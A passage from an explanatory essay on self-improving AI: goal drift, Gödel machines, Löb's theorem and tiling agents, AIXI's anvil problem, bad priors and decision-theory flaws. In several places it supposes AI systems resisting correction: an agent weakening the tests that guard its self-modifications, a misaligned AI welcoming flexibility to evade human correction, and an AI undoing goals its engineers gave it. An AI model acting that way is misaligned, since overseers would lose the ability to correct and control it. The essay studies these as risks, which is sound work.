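Competition could change an AI's goal even more. Miller and colleagues consider a world of many equally advanced AIs in which falling slightly behind means death. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes other agents treat it well. Unless they agree to limit this, the survivors may end up with nearly the same goal, and the paperclip AI would hardly care about paperclips. Intelligence does change what an AI wants in this case, but it does so because of pressure from rivals, and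 the AI need not discover anything about what is worth wanting. An AI already far more powerful than everyone else would face no such pressure and would probably keep its goal.

### Fixing what it sees as flaws

MIRI argues that an AI will fix only what it counts as a flaw, and this applies to its goals as well as its curiosity. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care whether it ever comes to. MIRI compares it to a serial killer, and says that more intelligence and discipline would be more likely to make him more dangerous than to make him kinder. People do sometimes become kinder as they learn more and resolve their inner conflicts. MIRI explains that those people already had kind impulses that could win, whereas an AI might have none.

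MIRI's argument doesn't depend on the AI having a single, settled goal like the paperclip maximiser's. Training might give an AI several conflicting drives, and it would have to decide between them when it reflected on itself. MIRI's example is a system with one drive that leads it to inflame users' psychosis and another that leads it to make things up. The system would settle any conflict between them using whatever other strange drives governed its thinking at the time. Better reasoning could then change what such an AI wanted, though not necessarily in a way we would consider an improvement.

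Häggström discusses a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong about where an AI's goal might settle as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere in the space of possible goals. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it will settle on the one goal that morality prescribes. But there might instead be a moderate number of goals on which it could settle, in which case many AIs would drift from their starting goals towards the nearest of these. Developers would then need to know which goal an AI was drifting towards as well as which one it started with. MIRI warns that even if engineers managed to give an AI some humane goals, it could quickly undo their work if it decided on reflection that it would rather have others.

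## The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting one's own changes

An AI that plans to improve itself many times needs each change to be very reliable. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the AI's goal or its reasoning, the AI has only about a 37% chance of keeping both intact through 1,000 changes. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk from each change would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Tests alone could hardly make the AI that sure of a change, but a mathematical proof might.

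### A program that waits for a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that it should. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the software, including itself. The machine also has a list of axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. They describe:

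- the hardware, including how each instruction changes what is in memory
- the machine's own initial software
- whatever is known about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function, which takes into account the time and resources spent on computing

The searcher tries out short programs, each of which can write a possible rewrite and a proof about it. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something the machine observes in its own memory, so an invalid step can't get in. The searcher wants a proof of one kind of statement:

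expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

When the machine finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the rule that it must wait for a proof.

The right-hand side stops the machine from taking the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 100 hours left and makes 10 paperclips an hour. One rewrite would raise this to 20 an hour but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000 paperclips. If the machine carries on instead, after 10 hours the searcher will find a rewrite that makes 40 an hour, for a total of 10 × 10 + 90 × 40 = 3,700. Continuing is better, so if the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove that the first rewrite is. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this by showing that any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher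 to produce a different one.

A Gödel machine values good reasoning only as a means. Schmidhuber imagines a simple world in which the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever. If the machine's problem solver needs a long set-up phase before it can act, the machine may find a short proof that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful could be one of them. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves anything it could act on.

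Other proofs exist but take too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving shorter programs more. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the searcher's time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes on the order of 10^23 steps, or about a day on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second. If the program had 30 instructions and needed the same number of steps, the search would take about 30 million years. The Gödel machine can speed up its searcher, but only after it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

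Schmidhuber thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. But engineers routinely adopt useful changes without proving anything about them, so a Gödel machine would have to pass up many improvements that a competent programmer would make in an afternoon.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a rewrite will turn out well in the real world. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, and requiring a proof protects an agent only from mistakes in its reasoning. If the paperclip machine's axioms state that a second power station will open before its stored power runs out, it may be able to prove that it should melt down the first. The proof would contain no mistakes, but production would still end for good if the second station didn't open.

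### Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs also has trouble trusting other agents that rely on them, including its own later versions. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems that are strong enough to do arithmetic and to describe their own proofs. If T is such a system and P is any statement, then:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P.

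Suppose T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it. Then T could prove this for the statement 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, even if it is. It can prove that a particular statement is true if provable only when it can already prove the statement.

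The argument for Löb's theorem uses a sentence S, constructed to mean "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. If T proves S, then T proves "if T proves S, then P", since that is what S means. T can also confirm that it has proved S, so it proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". Together with our supposition, this gives a proof of "if T proves S, then P".
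3. But that is S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can confirm that it has proved S, and step 2 then gives it P.

Suppose the paperclip machine acts only when it can prove in T that an act is safe, meaning it won't end paperclip production. The machine is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that the successor won't melt down the power station unless T proves that doing so is safe. But to approve the successor, the machine also needs to prove that if T proves melting down the station is safe, then doing so is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this in T only if it can prove in T that melting down the station is safe.

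The machine would therefore have to check every act its successor might take, even though the successor is just as careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor built on the same principles, which would approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

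The obstacle still allows some self-improvement. A Gödel machine could, for example, prove that it should replace a subroutine with one that gives the same answers in half the time. The obstacle matters when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will prove and do.

### Approving a mind one cannot predict

An agent can't check everything a more intelligent successor will do in advance, because if it could predict all of the successor's acts, it wouldn't need the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

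In *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself, even ones far more intelligent than it is. An agent must answer this before it can judge whether an upgrade would be a catastrophic error. Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that humans could foresee what a greater intelligence would do.

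An agent faces the same question even when it only decides to think for longer. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that can reason about itself. It wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, yet it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be. Similarly, it makes sense for the paperclip machine to check its calculation only if it has some trust in the reasoning it will use to check. An agent is reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it would want itself to think.

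### Weaker successors and postponed work

An agent can get around this obstacle by building a successor that relies on a weaker system. Suppose T1 consists of T0 plus an axiom that whatever T0 proves is true. An agent that reasons in T1 can approve a successor that reasons in T0. But each generation then has to be weaker than the last, whereas a self-improving AI is supposed to become stronger. If the first agent starts 100 levels above T0, the line ends after 100 successors.

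Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss of strength, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. Some repairs create the opposite danger, an agent that trusts its successors too much. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent needs to press a button once, on any day. On Monday it proves that its Tuesday version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to that version. Each later version reasons the same way about the next day, so none of them ever presses the button.

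An agent could instead give up on certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99.9% confident that its later conclusions will be right without being able to prove it. However, Armstrong did not show that such an agent would approve successors like itself.

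### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that can be uncertain about mathematics. It might give a 10% probability to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, and revise this once it calculates the digit. Its probabilities are the prices in an imaginary market where programs buy and sell bets on mathematical claims. It sets the prices so that no program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

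This standard is easier to meet than the usual ban on Dutch books. Demski and colleagues explain that the usual argument assumes a bookmaker who can see every logical consequence of an agent's beliefs. No agent with limited computing power could be safe from such a bookmaker. Logical induction requires only that an agent's beliefs be hard to exploit.

Reasoners that meet the standard come to trust their own later beliefs. If such a reasoner learns only that it will be more than 90% confident of a claim after another year of thought, it should already be about 90% confident or more. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the reasoner expects its later beliefs to be about as accurate as its confidence implies, but hasn't proved that they will be true.

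Logical induction is probably the best formal account so far of how an agent could rationally trust its own future reasoning, but Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it hasn't had time to make them consistent. An AI that must decide this week whether to install an upgrade can't wait for its beliefs to settle. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, and an agent that modifies itself has to trust its later decisions too. Demski and Martín Soto worked on a decision theory for logical inductors, but their work did not lead to a proof that such agents would approve of their successors.

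### Trust in one's later decisions

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a simpler kind of agent never strictly prefers modifying itself. This agent always makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. It doesn't need to know what it will choose later, as long as it knows that it will use the same method.

One assumption is that the agent's way of making decisions doesn't keep it from a better outcome. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does best to press red now, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent with this problem could gain by rewriting itself.

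Other assumptions are harder to accept. Each modification can change only the agent's response to a single observation. The agent must also know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent that consistently overrated its future choices would satisfy this assumption. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent would be content with its reasoning, which could still be bad.

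Demski and colleagues hope to allow larger modifications, but they expect some restrictions to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any point it has seen only some of the consequences. Permanent changes are also the most likely to be catastrophic errors.

### Nearly perfect agents

Developers of real systems don't wait for proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system described in a later section, edits its own code and tests the results. It therefore matters how much an agent can lose through self-modification if its reasoning is good but imperfect.

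Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, provided it predicts the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent falls slightly short of perfect rationality in any of four ways. The agent may make slightly suboptimal choices, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or the wrong discount factor (the number γ that gives later steps less weight).

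Only poor choices can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially. Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step and its discount factor γ is 0.9, so its discounted total can be at most 10. Its choices are always within 0.1 of the best, so it never gives up more than 1% of this maximum. It considers an upgrade that would work perfectly for 44 steps and then score 0 forever. Measured from step 45, the loss would be the full 10. But at the start, that loss counts for only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it might accept the upgrade.

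In general, if the agent's margin of error is ε, the loss as seen from step t can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum. With γ at 0.9, the possible loss grows by about 11% at every step. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it would have to stay within 0.1 of the best at every step. Less discounting slows the deterioration. If γ is 0.99 and the margin is again 1% of the maximum, the agent can lose everything by step 460 instead of step 45.

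The table shows the largest possible losses under the formulas in Tětek and colleagues' paper, as a share of the most the agent could achieve. In the first three rows, γ is 0.9.

| Imperfection | Seen from step 1 | Seen from step 21 | Seen from step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 worse than the best | 1% | 8% | 100% |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
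| Uses γ = 0.9 when 0.99 is correct | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The last three losses don't grow, because the agent still makes the choices it judges best and so won't adopt a change that looks worse to it. But they can be large from the start. If the agent's beliefs can be wrong by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the limit on its loss rises from 17% to about 95%. So an overconfident agent may lose nearly everything even if its errors never compound.

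Whether the upgrade that fails at step 45 is a catastrophic error depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the agent really cares so little about later steps, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard. But if it discounts only because planning for the distant future is too difficult, it has ruined most of what it wanted. Tětek and colleagues think the second reason is more likely.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human corrects it. They also suspect that knowing its choices were imperfect would not necessarily help an agent, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

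### Proving the wrong thing

Proof doesn't help much if an agent proves only that a change is good for it now. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility, given the evidence it has. Unlike a Gödel machine, this agent doesn't have to compare the consequences for the rest of its life.

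Suppose the agent is learning to tell safe readings on a dial from dangerous ones, and it calls a reading safe when a polynomial is positive there. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, which is enough to fit any pattern of labels on d + 1 readings. If the agent has 10 readings, it can fit them all with a polynomial of degree 9, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Raising the degree may help the agent fit its evidence better, but once the degree is high enough to fit any labels, a perfect fit gives it no reason to expect that it will get the next reading right.

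Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension. They measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its capacity, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, the capacity is d + 1. A learner may have a guarantee that, with enough examples, it will probably do almost as well as the best rule available to it, whatever process produces the examples. Their main theorem is that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if all the rules it could ever reach through its changes, taken together, have finite capacity.

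The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes. An AI that acts in the world will often change the source of its own data, which makes learning harder. To prove that self-improvement can destroy the guarantee, Wang and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility rewards extra capacity and that the agent can always add more without fitting its evidence worse. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, although an agent might keep adding it for other reasons. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice. Large neural networks can fit random labels, yet they often make good predictions from real data.

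Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a change only if the new rules stay within a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and the change reduces errors on separate test data by a clear margin. Suppose the error rate measured on the test data can be off by up to 3 percentage points, and the agent wants every change to really lower its error rate by at least 2 points. It should then require an improvement of 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 points on the test data. If its error rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10%, it can accept at most 10 changes. It would usually reject a change that really lowered its error rate by 5 points.

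The agent may have reason to weaken these tests, since they block changes that would raise its immediate utility. The tests therefore need protection, and whatever protects them needs protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, having someone else enforce them, or applying similar tests to any change in the tests, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to human attempts to correct an AI. If an AI's changes to itself make it too flexible, it may satisfy every correction it receives without applying the lesson to new cases. A misaligned AI that wanted to resist human correction might welcome this, but the same flexibility could also prevent it from learning from its own mistakes.

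### How much certainty to demand

A self-improving agent must decide how sure to be before it changes itself. If it insists on proof, it will reject most useful changes, and may be unable to approve any successor more intelligent than itself. If it accepts changes that are only probably safe, the risks add up with each change. It could compromise by demanding proof for changes to its goal or to the part of it that approves changes, and relying on tests for everything else. This would protect the most important parts, but it would also preserve any flaws they already had.

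By its own standard, an agent may do better to accept upgrades that are probably safe than to make only those it can prove safe. Suppose each upgrade raises the paperclip machine's output by 1% and has a 0.1% chance of ruining it. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it survives, its output is about 21,000 times the original. Its expected output is therefore about 7,700 times the original. If it could prove that 10 of the upgrades were safe and made only those, it would gain about 10%. A machine that maximised expected paperclips would make all 1,000 upgrades, even though they would probably ruin it.

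This is a sensible gamble only if the machine is right about the risk. If the true chance of ruin is 2% per upgrade, each upgrade lowers its expected output, which falls to about 36% of its starting level after 100 upgrades. The machine's own record might not reveal the mistake. It has about a 36% chance of making 50 upgrades without harm at that risk, and as long as it is still working properly, it will find that none of its past upgrades ruined it.

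## AIXI, wrong priors and errors an agent may never find

An agent that underestimates the risk of its upgrades could discover the true risk by testing them on copies of itself first. It might never find other flaws, because it would misread the test results, see no reason to run the test, or not survive to learn from it. Theorists have found such flaws even in agents that are otherwise close to ideal.

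### How AIXI learns

AIXI is an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. On each turn, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called a reward, which might be the number of paperclips made that day. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward.

AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be producing the replies. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so simpler theories get more weight. After each reply, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the reply best. It then values an action a at

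Σ w(p) × V(p, a)

where w(p) is the present weight of program p, and V(p, a) is the total reward AIXI would get if p were true and it did a and then followed its best plan.

For example, a 10-bit program might give a paperclip press a 50% chance of breaking down each day, while a 13-bit program predicts exactly which days it will fail. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. If the longer program keeps being right, the two have equal weight after three days, and after 13 days the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter.

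Hutter thinks there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer could run it, so he also designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Even AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, or about 10^30 × t for programs of up to 100 bits.

### The anvil

Hutter models the agent and its environment as separate machines, each with a memory that the other can't reach. The environment can change what AIXI observes but not how AIXI calculates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside the world they act on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI can't learn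 otherwise, because every environment it considers is computable and AIXI is not, so none of its theories describes a world in which a physical machine is doing AIXI's thinking.

*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that a close approximation to AIXI, given a robot arm and an anvil, would eventually drop the anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". It would expect to keep choosing actions afterward, whatever the anvil did to its computer. Watching an anvil crush an identical machine wouldn't teach it otherwise, because it would treat that as just another event in its input.

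The machine would not necessarily destroy itself. Some of its theories predict that all reward stops once the anvil falls, and if it gave them enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. But it lacks the best reason for believing them, which is that the anvil would crush the hardware it runs on. If it does drop the anvil, it will no longer be working and so can't learn from the result.

Many people have believed that an immaterial soul does their thinking and still avoided falling anvils, but they also had pain, fear and parents to keep them safe while they learned. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a similar suggestion from Hutter, in which a human watches the machine and lowers its reward as it starts to lift the anvil, because a punishment after the anvil has fallen would come too late. This could work for anvils, but it protects the machine only from dangers that the human foresees.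 The machine would still be sure that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories.

Engineers could also tamper harmlessly with the hardware, so that the arm sometimes does something the machine didn't choose. If the machine worked out what it would have chosen and compared this with what the arm did, it could learn that events inside the computer affect its actions. It might then infer that dropping an anvil on the computer would affect them permanently. The engineers would have to do this tampering before giving it the anvil.

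### Versions of AIXI that are part of the world

Other repairs change what AIXI can believe. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, which can consider environments as complicated as itself by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own future choices and learns to predict them along with everything else. In the most extreme proposal, by Orseau and Ring, the agent is just some of the bits in the environment's memory. This allows for the possibility that an anvil could destroy the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

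Wyeth and Hutter also analyse the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It uses a single set of programs to predict both its own actions and the environment's replies. They prove that it can fail in a very simple world, where the reward is 1 whenever the action is 1 and 0 whenever the action is 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. No program could generate those sequences, though, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A correction that makes its probabilities add up to 100% lets it learn any environment that doesn't involve chance.

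### Too little exploration, or too much

AIXI can also keep a false belief forever without coming to harm. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a strange enough language a silly theory can have a very short program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this dependence to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

Suppose a machine has always pressed the left of two levers, with rewards between 0 and 1. It gives a 99% probability to the theory that pressing the right lever would end all reward for ever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call "hell". It therefore expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from the right lever. If the left lever gives 0.02, the machine will press it for ever, even if the right lever would give 1. The theory about hell makes the same predictions about the left lever as ordinary theories do, so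 nothing the machine sees will ever count against that theory. Like the overconfident agent that skips a check, the machine is choosing sensibly given what it believes. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable way of behaving, some prior would make AIXI stick to it unless AIXI expected almost no reward from doing so.

Making the agent sometimes try actions that look bad is the obvious remedy, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this can be fatal. Their proof covers agents that explore enough to be certain of eventually acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since an action that has always brought low reward might later bring high reward. If each try at some dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it will almost certainly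 destroy itself within 1,000 tries. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to do anything that might destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the world never offers the agent near-perfect reward for ever, since an agent with such an offer could stop exploring.

The usual definition of optimal behavior compares an agent that has fallen into a trap only with the best it could do from inside the trap, so the agent can still count as acting optimally. Much research avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to any earlier situation, which rules out catastrophic errors.

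Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore on its behalf and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to defer. A human could mentor an AI through dangers such as anvils and power stations, but a misaligned superintelligence about to build its own successor would have trouble finding a mentor who had survived doing the same.

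### A rule that every failure confirms

A prior affects how an agent reads evidence as well as whether it looks for any. Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next ball is red:

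(red balls so far + 1) / (balls so far + 2) = 4/11

But if the agent is sure that the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, it will conclude that seven red and four white remain, so the chance that the next ball is red is 7/11.

Yudkowsky then imagines minds that expect an event to become less likely the more often it happens. Suppose a method has failed all nine times it was tried. Laplace's rule gives it a (0 + 1)/(9 + 2) chance of working next time, or 1 in 11. The reversed rule counts failures as successes, which gives (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 10 in 11.

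An agent that used the reversed rule would soon notice that its predictions kept failing. But to decide whether to keep the rule, it would use the rule itself to predict whether it would work next time. After nine failures it would be 10/11 confident that the rule would work, and after 99 failures, 100/101. It would therefore cite the rule's past failures as its reason for keeping it. Only successes would lower its confidence, which would be 1/11 after nine correct predictions and no failures.

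Humans also have to judge their own reasoning by using it. Yudkowsky answers that we can at least explain why our brains might be reliable, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated animals that reasoned in reverse. Training would do the same to AIs that reasoned this way. A system that expected every failed approach to work next time couldn't learn to play chess or write a program, so no superintelligence could use the reversed rule for everything.

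It might still reason that badly about one subject its training never covered. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their religious faith do so using the ordinary reasoning they already had, when they notice, for example, that nobody answers their prayers. An AI could find such a flaw in the same way, but only if it used its sounder methods to judge the faulty one.

Less absurd priors can also be hard to escape. Suppose the agent that is sure about the urn can install a new predictor that would make it bet on white. The agent thinks it has a 64% chance of winning if it bets on red and a 36% chance if it follows the new predictor, so it refuses the upgrade. If it had given other theories even a little probability, further draws could have changed its mind.

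### A decision rule that fixes only the future

An agent with accurate beliefs could still have a poor rule for choosing between actions. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take either the first of two boxes or both. The first contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The second contains $1,000. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

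A causal decision theorist chooses actions by what they will cause. Its choice can't change what is in the boxes, so it takes both to get the extra $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes get $11,000 on average, and agents that take only the first get $990,000.

A causal decision theorist that could rewrite itself would only partly fix this. Suppose it can do so at 7 a.m. and knows that a predictor will read its code at 8. Turning itself into an agent that takes one box will cause the predictor to put in the million, so it makes the change. But if a different predictor read the code at 6, nothing the agent does at 7 can affect that prediction, so it will design a successor that still takes both boxes in that case. Arbital calls this successor *Son of CDT*, after causal decision theory (CDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) likewise concludes that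 such an agent would abandon its rule for future dilemmas but keep it for any already under way. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent that hadn't rewritten itself in time would be dismayed at having used the rule but would still take both boxes.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that if the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, the agent would never have a chance to rewrite itself in time. The paper also describes a partial solution for cases where the predictor simulates the agent, since the agent may not know whether it is the simulation. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so a causal decision theorist would take one box. This doesn't help against a predictor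 that doesn't need to run a simulation.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who exploits an agent that follows causal decision theory. He has the agent's original code and a virus that would do $150 million of damage. He will release the virus and demand $100 million to remove it, but only if the code shows that the agent would pay. The causal decision theorist would pay, because paying costs less than the damage. An agent certain to refuse would never face the virus. But the causal decision theorist can't change what its original code shows, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, and any successor it designed would pay too.

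Some philosophers deny that this is a flaw, because they think taking both boxes is rational and the predictor rewards irrationality. Even if they are wrong, the agent loses out only when someone has its old code and can use it to predict what the agent will do. Developers keep old versions of their models, so the first condition is easy to meet. Humans would struggle to predict a superintelligence, but a rival AI might be able to.

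### Which flaws an agent would keep

A single trait can also be reflectively stable if an agent that has it would only turn itself into, or build, agents that share it. LessWrong's *reflective stability* contrasts this with reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent would accept a successor with the same trait. A machine that accepts any plan expected to yield at least 1,000 paperclips would accept a successor with the same standard, but it might also accept one that makes as many paperclips as possible, so the standard is consistent but not stable. Wanting only paperclips is normally stable. Causal decision theory is not, because an agent that uses it would replace it, though the replacement would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the prediction came before the rewrite.

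In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky uses this idea to predict which faults a self-improving AI would correct. If it misunderstands general relativity, loses at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, we can expect the problem to disappear as its general abilities improve. But we can't expect those improvements to correct its goals, its prior or its decision rule, because the AI uses these to judge what counts as an improvement. This extends MIRI's point that an AI will fix only what it counts as a flaw.

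Even so, "never" is too strong for most real systems. Reflective stability concerns the changes an agent would choose to make, but training changes an AI without its approval. Training can also remove fatal flaws. If a machine drops an anvil on itself in a simulation, it gets a low score, and the developers adjust it and start again. This works only if the simulation includes the danger and represents the damage correctly.

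The flaws most likely to survive training are those it rarely or never exposes. Suppose an AI trains on 10 million tasks. A flaw that causes a failure once in 1,000 tasks will show up about 10,000 times, and training will probably remove it. A flaw that causes a failure once in 100 million tasks has only about a 10% chance of showing up. If the AI then makes a billion decisions of the same kind after training, the flaw will cause about ten failures, and one may be enough to ruin it. An AI's first attempt to build something more intelligent than itself could expose such a flaw, since no developer could have trained it on realistic examples.

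### Whether extreme capability makes such mistakes rare

Juggins, a writer on AI risk, argues that superintelligences will make catastrophic mistakes. One respondent agrees about the earliest ones, which may be good engineers but bad strategists and may build successors that are misaligned even with their makers. But the respondent argues that mistakes will almost disappear at some extreme level of capability, because an agent at that level would understand the world by simulating it.

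A statistical model with a million adjustable numbers can fit past data by luck and then fail in new conditions. A simulation of a million atoms needs far fewer, because every atom obeys the same rules. It therefore needs less data and should be more reliable in new conditions. A superintelligence could use a simulation of atoms to build a simpler model of molecules, then use that to build a model of cells, and so on up to people and the whole world.

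This is a good answer to mistakes that come from too little data. It would help the paperclip machine predict whether its second power station will open on time. It helps less with the flaws discussed in this section. A causal decision theorist with a perfect simulation of Newcomb's predictor would know that the first box was empty and would still take both. An agent whose bad prior made it doubt the simulation would gain little from the simulation's accuracy.

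A more capable agent may also attempt more things that it can't undo. Suppose greater intelligence cuts each irreversible decision's risk of ruin from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the agent now makes 10,000 such decisions instead of 10. Its overall chance of ruin rises from about 10% to about 63%.

The reply acknowledges that an agent can't safely simulate a mind more intelligent than its own, since running the simulation would amount to building the mind. It suggests that a wise agent would stop others from building such a mind and take its time. If the universe lasts a trillion years, a delay of 1,000 years uses up a billionth of the future, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of ruin by more than about one in a billion. This assumes that the agent values the distant future as much as the near future, that nothing destroys it in the meantime, and that it can recognise the danger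 it is waiting to avoid. AIXI could plan for 1,000 years without considering that an anvil might stop it thinking, because none of its theories includes that possibility.

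## Philosophical errors that no test reveals

Time to think helps most with questions whose answers an agent can check. If a machine designs a power station badly, the station fails, and if it makes a mistake in a proof, a program can find the faulty line. But no experiment shows which way of dividing a surplus is fair, or what an agent should conclude from its own existence. A superintelligence could be far better than any human at everything it can check and still be poor at philosophy, and it might then act on a philosophical mistake at an enormous scale.

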